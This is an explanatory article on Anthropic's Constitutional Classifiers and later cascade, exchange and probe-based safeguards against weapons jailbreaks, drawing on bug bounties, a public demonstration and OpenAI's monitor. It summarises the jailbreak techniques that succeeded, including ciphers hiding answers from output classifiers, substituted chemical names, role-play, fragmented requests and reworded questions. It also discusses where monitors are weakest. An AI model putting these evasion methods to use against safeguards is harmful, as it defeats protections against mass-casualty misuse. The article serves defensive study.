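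$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k).$$

The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ equals $-\ln p_k$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, the usual loss for predicting the next token, is a regularizer that helps keep the model from overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

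The first five words of a weapon recipe are labeled "harmful" even if they are "First, gather the following equipment", because the label applies to the whole answer. This trains the classifier to predict whether the full answer will be harmful. If 30% of the training answers that begin with certain words turn out to be harmful, the loss is lowest when the score after those words is 0.3. The score then rises or falls as the answer becomes more specific. A classifier trained to recognize only harmful text that has already been written would tend to react after the user had read it. Labeling whole answers also means no one has to decide at which word each recipe becomes dangerous.

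Training scores the classifier on every token separately, but in deployment a single score above the threshold stops the answer for good. Suppose a harmless answer has 500 tokens, and the classifier gives 0.02 after every token except the hundredth, where it gives 0.9. That one mistake would probably cut the answer off in deployment, but it adds only 2.3 to a total training loss of about 12.

To fix this, the researchers use the running maximum, the highest score so far. In the same example, the running maximum stays at 0.9 from the hundredth token to the end and the loss rises to about 925, so training now strongly discourages isolated spikes. The running maximum also suits harmful answers, because the classifier's score doesn't have to stay high through a harmless closing paragraph.

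The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token affects how training adjusts the model, which can make training unstable. So the researchers start with separate scores and move gradually to the maximum. If $s_k$ is the raw score after token $k$, then

$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j,$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The output classifier would have been more accurate if it completed a sentence, as the input classifier does, but the researchers had it score every token because that made streaming simpler. Among 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, they found 117 that the output classifier stopped only after harmful information had appeared.

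### The bug bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Their task was to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak would have earned up to $15,000. The target model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers fine-tuned from the same model.

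The usual figure for the red-teaming effort, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the periods in which each participant was active and calibrated the result against 69 participants' own reports. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The true figure could be lower because participants may have exaggerated their hours.

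In some ways the attackers had advantages over a real misuser. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, and for most of the program it told them which of their answers had passed, then let them try once more. But their financial incentive was modest. Payouts totaled $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and an answer earned its reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, with nothing extra paid for going beyond that.

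Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed those that were inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, but nine answered more than six questions to that standard. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining all their reports. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) reported that nobody got more than five answers, which is true only for single reports judged by the stricter standard.

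The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. Four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, and more than 30 did for the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest one, the bounty might well have ended differently.

The attackers tried role-play, the "Do Anything Now" template, encodings, text inside images, and long conversations that escalated slowly. The best-scoring reports mostly used simpler methods. These attackers reworded the question in vaguer, more innocent terms or asked for very long answers, which were more likely to include something the graders were looking for. Some well-known jailbreaks that state a harmful request openly, such as "God-Mode", did not appear in the successful reports.

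The prototype was robust but impractical to deploy, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told SecurityInfoWatch that it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter can hold off a couple of hundred motivated people for two months, but not that a usable filter would do the same.

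### How the grading worked

Anthropic used a rubric to decide whether an answer contained "half the detail". For each question, a helpful-only model wrote five answers. Another model listed the key phrases in each, grouped them by topic, and merged the five lists into one, keeping what most of the answers had in common. A grader counted how many of these topics a submitted answer covered. A typical answer from the helpful-only model covered about two-thirds of them. To pass in the bounty, an answer had to cover at least half as many topics as the helpful-only model's answers did on average, rounded up to a whole number ($\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is that average).

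One question, about extracting a plant toxin, had a rubric of 12 topics and a pass mark of five. A participant asked a vaguer question that named neither the toxin nor the plant, and the answer scored eight, compared with ten for an openly harmful answer from the helpful-only model. Another participant passed with five points by combining general advice on plant chemistry from several prompts.

Sharma and colleagues read such answers and concluded that many were far less useful to a poisoner than their scores suggest. An answer earns points under the rubric for mentioning a centrifuge, even if the reader couldn't tell what to put in it. If they are right, the attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguard, and the bounty's results overstate how much harmful information got out.

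This is probably true of the answers that consist of textbook generalities. It is less convincing for the reworded questions, because the attacker knows what the vague words stand for and can put the real ones back, and some general procedures work just as well on a dangerous substance as on a harmless one. Only an expert could say how much is lost, and Anthropic was judging its own product. The researchers acknowledge that the rubric could produce errors in both directions.

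Breaking a judgment into parts is still better than asking a model for a single verdict. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic graders with human judgments on two sets of answers. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, much as a rubric does. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single verdict, did much worse. On the second set, which contained no outright refusals, more than a third of the jailbreaks it counted as successful had failed according to the human labels. Errors like these inflate attack success rates and make them hard to compare across studies.

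One red-teaming report seemed at first to show the model answering all ten questions. A bug in the surrounding system had caused this by delivering up to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, but users could still receive the paragraph, and testing the classifier alone would have missed the bug.

### What each part contributed

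To separate the effects of the different defenses, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty against several versions of the system. They counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
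| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The figure in the first row is surprisingly low for a helpful-only model, which refuses almost nothing. Participants had probably disguised their questions so heavily that even a willing model no longer gave the harmful answer, so disguise makes an attack less effective regardless of the defense.

Refusal training removed only about 2 of the 16 percentage points. The input classifier removed 12 more, and the output classifier then stopped three-quarters of the rest. The table doesn't show which classifier is better, because the output classifier received only what the input classifier missed. The sample also consists mostly of failed attempts, which a real attacker would discard while reusing the few that worked.

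The researchers then ran the same prompts against improved classifiers, which let even fewer through while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 44%. But this was a weak test, because the participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to the new system.

### How much a partial jailbreak is worth

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty produced many of these partial jailbreaks, including nine reports that answered at least seven of the ten questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give, so the defense can hardly be called a complete success.

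Sharma and colleagues have a reply, in the form of a simple model of a weapons project. They suppose that the project has $N$ steps, all of which must succeed, and that the steps are independent. With fully detailed help, a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time. With half the detail, the chance is 50%. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of the steps, as the best participant did, and half the detail on the other 40%. The chances of completing the project are then

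$$P_{\text{unguarded}} = 0.95^N, \qquad P_{\text{guarded}} = (0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5)^N = 0.77^N.$$

For ten steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of success from 60% to 7%. For 50 steps, they reduce it from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, a factor of roughly 36,000. The researchers report a median factor of 100,000. Because small gaps in the model's help multiply across steps, a jailbreak that works 60% of the time is far less than 60% as useful as a universal one.

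The researchers offer this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on assuming that a failed step ends the project. If the attacker instead notices each failure and can try every step up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, the chance of getting past a step rises to $1 - 0.05^3$, or 99.99%, without the classifiers, and to $1 - 0.23^3$, or 98.8%, with them.

| | Unguarded | Guarded | Reduction |
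|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, one try each | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 50 steps, one try each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| 10 steps, three tries each | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1-fold |
| 50 steps, three tries each | 99.4% | 54% | 1.8-fold |

With two extra tries per step, almost all the benefit disappears. Real projects must fall somewhere in between. A second attempt takes time and materials, may attract attention, and won't help if the model leaves out the same essential detail again. Many non-experts couldn't tell which of 50 steps had gone wrong. Still, people learn from failure, so Willison's worry about partial jailbreaks is stronger than the original calculation suggests. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak that preserves the full detail, the chance of success is the same for guarded and unguarded models.

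### A version that users could tolerate

In the second half of their paper, Sharma and colleagues built a system that a company could deploy, covering only chemical weapons. They wrote a much longer harmless list, used more training data and more kinds of rewriting, and replaced the large classifiers with ones based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smaller classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

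This time the researchers created about 10,000 synthetic attack prompts by combining known jailbreak techniques, ciphers, translations and rewordings. They discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. The remaining prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% once the classifiers were in place. No single transformation got answers to all ten target questions.

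A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used jailbreak methods that were absent from the classifiers' training. Surprisingly, the output classifier did better on these than on prompts using familiar methods, possibly because the held-out jailbreaks impaired the main model more and its garbled answers were easier to flag.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That was 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase also isn't directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because a system that guards against one kind of weapon has less to block. The 1.74% for the improved classifiers with broader coverage is a fairer comparison with the prototype.

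The classifiers would affect chemists more than other users. In conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of the exchanges that Claude hadn't refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes are partly due to small models' limited ability in advanced chemistry.

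The system needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone. Nearly all of that went into processing prompts. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, including documents and earlier messages, and about 600 tokens of output.

The small fine-tuned classifiers were also more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt, even when the prompt included 32 examples. OpenAI found that fine-tuning improved results only modestly on its public tests of ordinary moderation. Fine-tuning seems to help more when people are trying to fool the classifier, perhaps because the training data can include their tricks.

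The 4.4% is a weaker result than it may sound because it is an average over prompts that a program generated, whereas a human attacker would study the failures and change the prompt. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most prompts in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on wrongful blocking, which probably makes the figure look a little better than it should.

### The public demonstration

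From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported an early bug in the website that let some users advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

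No participant passed every level in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Sharma and colleagues judged that one, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. They considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, but neither had a single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. In all, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

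Attackers broke the demonstration system with about as much total effort as bounty participants had spent without finding a universal jailbreak. The two events used different questions and rules, and the demonstration's classifiers had to be tolerable to ordinary users. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that much of the prototype's resistance came from refusing so many requests.

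An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against the attacks those users had found. Both differences suggest that a real attack would be harder, though the second assumes that Anthropic notices the attack in time. The grader had minor faults. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26%.

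The successful methods included using ciphers to hide the answer from the output classifier and replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales had predicted the use of ciphers in a SecurityInfoWatch article published the day the demonstration opened. The input classifier had been trained to block any prompt that taught the model a cipher, but this was evidently not enough.

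Role-play, often set up through the system prompt, was also among the most successful strategies. This matters for the claim that such safeguards are persona-agnostic. The classifiers don't adopt a persona, and their training data include varied system prompts and jailbreak styles, yet some role-play scenarios still helped attackers get past them. Anthropic didn't publish how often role-play worked without a cipher or substitute words, so it's unclear whether role-play mainly got the main model to comply while another trick hid the answer, or also caused the classifiers to miss harmful content.

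Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, had told SecurityInfoWatch that nobody was calling the system bulletproof, and that the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take. By that measure, the classifiers had done fairly well. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their deployment with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only against biological weapons. The constitution now had a third category for uses that were relevant to the threat but might be legitimate. When someone reported a jailbreak, a language model would generate many similar attacks, and Anthropic would train the classifiers on them within days or weeks.

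Red-teamers continued to find jailbreaks in further bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four in later tests of a system with separate input and output classifiers. Each produced answers to every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours per jailbreak. Some attacks scattered fragments of the harmful request through the prompt, and others disguised the answer so that it could be understood only with the prompt.

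## What does a classifier gain by reading the prompt and the answer together?

Some exchanges are harmful only when the prompt and answer are read together, so separate input and output classifiers miss them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's two-classifier design further and identified two classes of attack that got past it.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a long, harmless text. No single passage contains the request, but the main model can put the pieces back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. An attacker can combine the two to get the request past the input classifier and the answer past the output classifier.

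An output classifier can learn to recognize some disguises without the prompt. A standard computer encoding, for example, means the same thing wherever it appears. Disguises are harder to recognize when only the prompt explains what the answer means.

### A harmless example

Suppose a book club's chatbot must never reveal the murderer in this month's novel. A member sends it a list of the six suspects and a list of six garden plants, and asks it to let each plant stand for the suspect in the same position. The member then asks which plant needs cutting back, and the chatbot answers, "The hydrangea."

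An output classifier that receives only the answer has no basis for blocking a remark about a hydrangea. An input classifier has more information, but the prompt contains no spoiler and can't be used to predict whether the chatbot will name the murderer, decline, or talk about gardening. A classifier that receives both texts can match the hydrangea to the housekeeper and flag the spoiler.

Joint reading also helps with split requests, because the answer may put the pieces back together. Suppose the member scatters pieces of the question through a long shopping list. An input classifier would have to detect a few odd words among hundreds. But if the chatbot begins its answer by reassembling the question, those words appear next to each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that real reconstruction attacks often became detectable at this point, because the reassembled text resembled the ciphers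 that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block.

Reading the prompt and the answer together helps only if the exchange shows what its vague words stand for. The bounty participant who asked about a plant toxin without naming it never had to explain those words to the model. An exchange classifier would have had only a vague question and a vague answer, so combining them would have added little.

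### How the exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. If the score is low enough, the main model begins to answer. After each new batch of tokens, the classifier scores everything from the start of the prompt to the latest token. The system stops the answer if any score crosses the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues gave their standard input classifier both the prompt and the answer as it was being generated. The classifier worked well without a new kind of training, perhaps because its template was already written for judging whether a dialogue was harmful.

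Scoring a long conversation repeatedly would take far more computation without prompt caching, which stores the computations for text the classifier has already processed. The average exchange in the study by Sharma and colleagues had 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. If a classifier scored such an exchange once before the answer began and then after every 50 tokens of the answer (an invented figure), it would go through the prompt 13 times and process about 255,000 tokens in all. With caching, it would process each token once, or about 19,900 in all.

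The exchange classifier still uses about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaces, because a larger model now processes every answer. In the older design, a model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the prompt, and a smaller model scored the answer. The exchange classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 3.5, does both jobs. If the older pair added 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

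Reading the prompt and answer together may also weaken security. An output classifier never receives the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to influence it directly. An exchange classifier does read the prompt, including any character or story that makes the request seem innocent. And because one model now judges both the prompt and the answer, a trick that fools it once may fool it throughout the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could keep an output classifier as a second line of defense, but they tested the simpler system with the exchange classifier alone.

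### Testing it against the older design

Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak in both systems that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in the first bounty, a model graded the answers against rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, each earning at least half the rubric points of an answer from a model without safeguards.

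The two systems received different amounts of red-teaming, so a simple count of vulnerabilities would favor the one that red-teamers attacked less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries red-teamers sent. They counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate exceeded 5%, to leave out people who might be using their access for something else.

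The table also includes a cheaper two-stage system, which Anthropic tested later.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Computing cost of safeguards | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 28% | 0.036% |

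Attackers found one vulnerability per 113,000 queries in the exchange classifier, less than half the rate of one per 53,000 in the other design. But they found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, so the difference could be due to chance. If both designs had been equally robust and each discovery independent of the others, the exchange classifier would have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, given its share of the queries, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

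There is also little data on the most serious attacks. The older system's four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Attackers found only one for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier's rate was only slightly lower, at 0.44 per 100,000 queries compared with 0.58 for the older system. The much longer search is encouraging, but the 100-hour figure comes from one person's report of one attack.

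The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, which also complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this made much difference, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The evidence for that finding is fairly strong, since refusal training stopped few of the attacks in the first bounty and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. But the difference in models could still matter, because a more capable model may be better at refusing and may also be better at following a complicated code and answering usefully in it.

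The discovery rate depends on how people attack. Someone who sends a thousand careless variations of one prompt adds a thousand queries to the denominator but may have little chance of finding a flaw that a thoughtful attacker might find in fifty. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing systems that similar people attacked in similar ways, and it doesn't give the chance that a particular misuser will succeed. A low rate also doesn't limit the damage once someone has found a jailbreak, since they can reuse or share it.

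Ordinary users seem to have benefited more clearly. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In its first week of deployment, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, about half the rate of the older pair. Differences in users and models may explain part of this. But context can also show that a suspicious answer is harmless. Instructions to dissolve a white powder, heat it and let crystals form are less alarming after a question about making rock candy.

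### A cheap first look at everything

The exchange classifier takes a lot of compute because it runs a fairly large model on every exchange, although almost all exchanges are harmless. A two-stage cascade avoids most of this computation. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision.

The small classifier can have a much lower threshold for flagging text than one that blocks text directly, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. At that setting, the classifier sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

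If $c_1$ is the cost of running the first classifier on an exchange, $c_2$ the cost of running the second, and $e$ the share of exchanges that go to the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and used about a third as much compute. With $c_1 = c_2/3$ and $e = 0.1$, the average compute is $0.43\,c_2$, and the first stage uses 77% of it. Reducing the second classifier's compute would therefore save little, while a first stage that needed almost no compute would save most of the total. This is why Anthropic's next version replaced the first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations.

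The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the second-stage classifier, which was fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. It already used three times less compute when it ran alone, thanks partly to improvements in the surrounding software. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the rough arithmetic above suggests. If the older pair of classifiers again added 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, the cascade would add less than 7%.

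A two-stage cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, which keeps false positives low but lets a harmful exchange through if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those that reach it. Together they catch 94%, slightly fewer than the second stage would catch if it examined every exchange and performed equally well. If the first stage caught only 80%, the total would fall to 76%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 80%.

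The first stage is an obvious target, since attackers who fool its weaker classifier can ignore the stronger one. Its low threshold makes it harder to fool. It flags a tenth of ordinary users' exchanges, so an attack has to look more innocent than many questions about cooking or homework. Only red-teaming can show whether attackers can do this consistently.

Red-teamers sent the cascade 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. Each one took them 33 hours to find on average, less than for the exchange classifier. None of the five got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

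Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants didn't find one under its rules. A well-funded group might employ people more like the outside experts.

Anthropic had also changed the rules between the campaigns. For the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practice on, along with their rubrics. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These changes should have helped attackers, which makes the cascade's result more impressive. Other changes may have lowered the discovery rate artificially. Queries no longer used up credits,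 so participants had less reason to limit them. Anthropic also paid less than before for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so someone with a jailbreak for six questions, which would count as a high-risk vulnerability, had less incentive to report it.

Even so, the second campaign slightly strengthens the case for joint reading, because both stages of the cascade are exchange classifiers. Together, the two newer systems had seven high-risk vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all three systems were equally robust, a split at least this favorable to the newer ones would occur by chance about 8% of the time. So joint reading probably makes attacks harder to find, but the size of the effect is unclear from these figures.

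### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers first check whether the content concerns one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a second model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. This model determines which category of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if the category is high-risk.

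In biology, the monitor is stricter than the main model's refusal training. It also restricts help that could make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process. OpenAI allows some of this help for vetted organizations, but it keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous categories.

OpenAI's cascade differs from Anthropic's mainly in the first stage. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, OpenAI's first tier looks for a topic, while theirs looks for attempted jailbreaks. A topic is easier to recognize because the first tier doesn't have to infer intent. A request about growing a pathogen is about biology whether a student, a vaccine developer or a fictional villain seems to be making it. But this also sends a lot of harmless biology to the reasoner, which is slower and uses more compute than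 a classifier that outputs a single token.

A topic filter should be weakest against content that seems unrelated to its topic, and coded answers are designed to seem unrelated. A filter for crime fiction would probably ignore a coded remark about a hydrangea. A classifier trained to notice ciphers and odd substitutions might flag the exchange even if it couldn't identify the topic. OpenAI's system has some protection against coded answers, because several classifiers can trigger the second tier and some of them use the main model's activations, which may reflect what the disguised words stand for.

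OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the conversation its reasoner receives when judging an answer. The monitor scans both prompts and answers, and OpenAI has expanded the context its monitoring systems use for users it considers high-risk in cybersecurity. This applies the idea of an exchange classifier to a longer stretch of text.

The companies report different things, so we can't tell whose monitor is more robust. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Neither result can be converted into vulnerabilities per query. The firms received feedback on what each stage of the safeguards had blocked, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

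OpenAI trains the main model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This separation proved useful with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), where OpenAI acknowledges that it adjusted the refusal boundaries after resistance to jailbreaks had worsened.

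An outside test shows that separate classifiers can help when a model's own refusals fail. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including an early one with the biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused without classifiers. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused the task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

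## Can harmful output be detected from the model's own activations?

In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model screened every exchange and accounted for 77% of the cost of the safeguards. The main model had already processed the same text and computed thousands of activations for every token. A probe computes a harm score from those activations, so no other model has to process the text.

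Activations may also be harder to disguise than words because they may reflect what a coded word stands for. Chowdhury and colleagues found that signs of a harmful request remain in the activations during role-play. These are reasons to try probes, but experiments are needed to show whether they work.

### A probe with two numbers

Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each token, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear probe multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to a constant. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −1, the raw score, or logit, is

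$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1,$$

and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability that the text is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A token with activations (3, 1) has a logit of 4 and a probability of 98%, while one with activations (1, 3) has a logit of −2 and a probability of 12%. On a graph of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the points with a probability of 50% form a straight line, with "harmful" on one side and "harmless" on the other. The probe therefore works only if a straight line separates the two groups reasonably well.

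The probe's weights come from training on labeled examples. Suppose a harmful text produces the activations (1, 2). The probe gives it a logit of −1 and a probability of 27%, which is too low. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation it multiplies. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become about 2.37 and −0.27, the constant becomes −0.63, and the probability for the same text rises to 77%. Repeating this over many examples gives a usable probe. The main model's weights stay fixed, so training a probe can't damage the model's other abilities.

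A real probe does the same thing with far more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

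### Scoring the answer as it grows

For their streaming probe, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers at token $t$ into one long list, $\psi_t$. With $W$ for the list of weights and $b$ for the constant, the logit after that token is

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

A system that acted on each logit separately would stop many harmless answers because of a single odd token. So during training the researchers average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

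$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 6, the average is about −3.4 and the probability is only 3%. But averaging also delays detection slightly. If an answer turned harmful and its logits jumped from −4 to 6 and stayed there, the average would become positive only at the seventh harmful token.

In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. This requires storing one number between tokens, while a true 16-token average requires storing the recent logits.

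### Why ordinary training misleads the probe

Each training exchange has one label for the whole exchange, which causes trouble when a harmful answer and a harmless one begin alike. Take the book club's chatbot again, which must not reveal the murderer. Asked about the novel, it might write either of these answers:

- "The novel opens at a country house in June. The housekeeper is the murderer."
- "The novel opens at a country house in June. The author finished it in 1931."

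After the same prompt, the activations during the shared opening are identical, because the model computes them only from the tokens so far. The probe must therefore give both openings the same probability $p$. But the spoiler's label is 1 and the other answer's label is 0, so the ordinary loss for each pair of matching tokens is

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the probe rates the opening 50% likely to be harmful ($p = 0.5$). A probe that correctly rated it 2% would have a loss of 3.93. Training therefore pushes the score up towards 50%, even though the opening is just a remark about a country house.

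The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built works as a forecaster in this way, which helps it react early. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues wanted a score that stays low until the answer actually becomes harmful. They weight the loss at each token by the probe's own score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

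Here $y$ is the label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same binary cross-entropy as before. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

In a simplified example, an answer has an opening and an ending, each with one averaged logit. If the probe gives the opening −4 and the ending +4, the opening has a weight of only 0.0003. It therefore adds about 0.001 to the loss, even though its low score disagrees with the answer's "harmful" label. With equal weights, it would add about 2. The weighting lets the probe score the opening correctly with almost no increase in loss.

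False alarms still produce a large loss. If the probe also gives +4 to the sentence about 1931, that mistake gets nearly all the weight, and the loss for the harmless answer is about 4. That penalty suits a streaming system, where one high score is enough to cut off the answer.

### A probe against a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

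The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It almost matched the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than the one a third of that size. It did worse when the smoothing or the weighted loss was removed, or when it used fewer layers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

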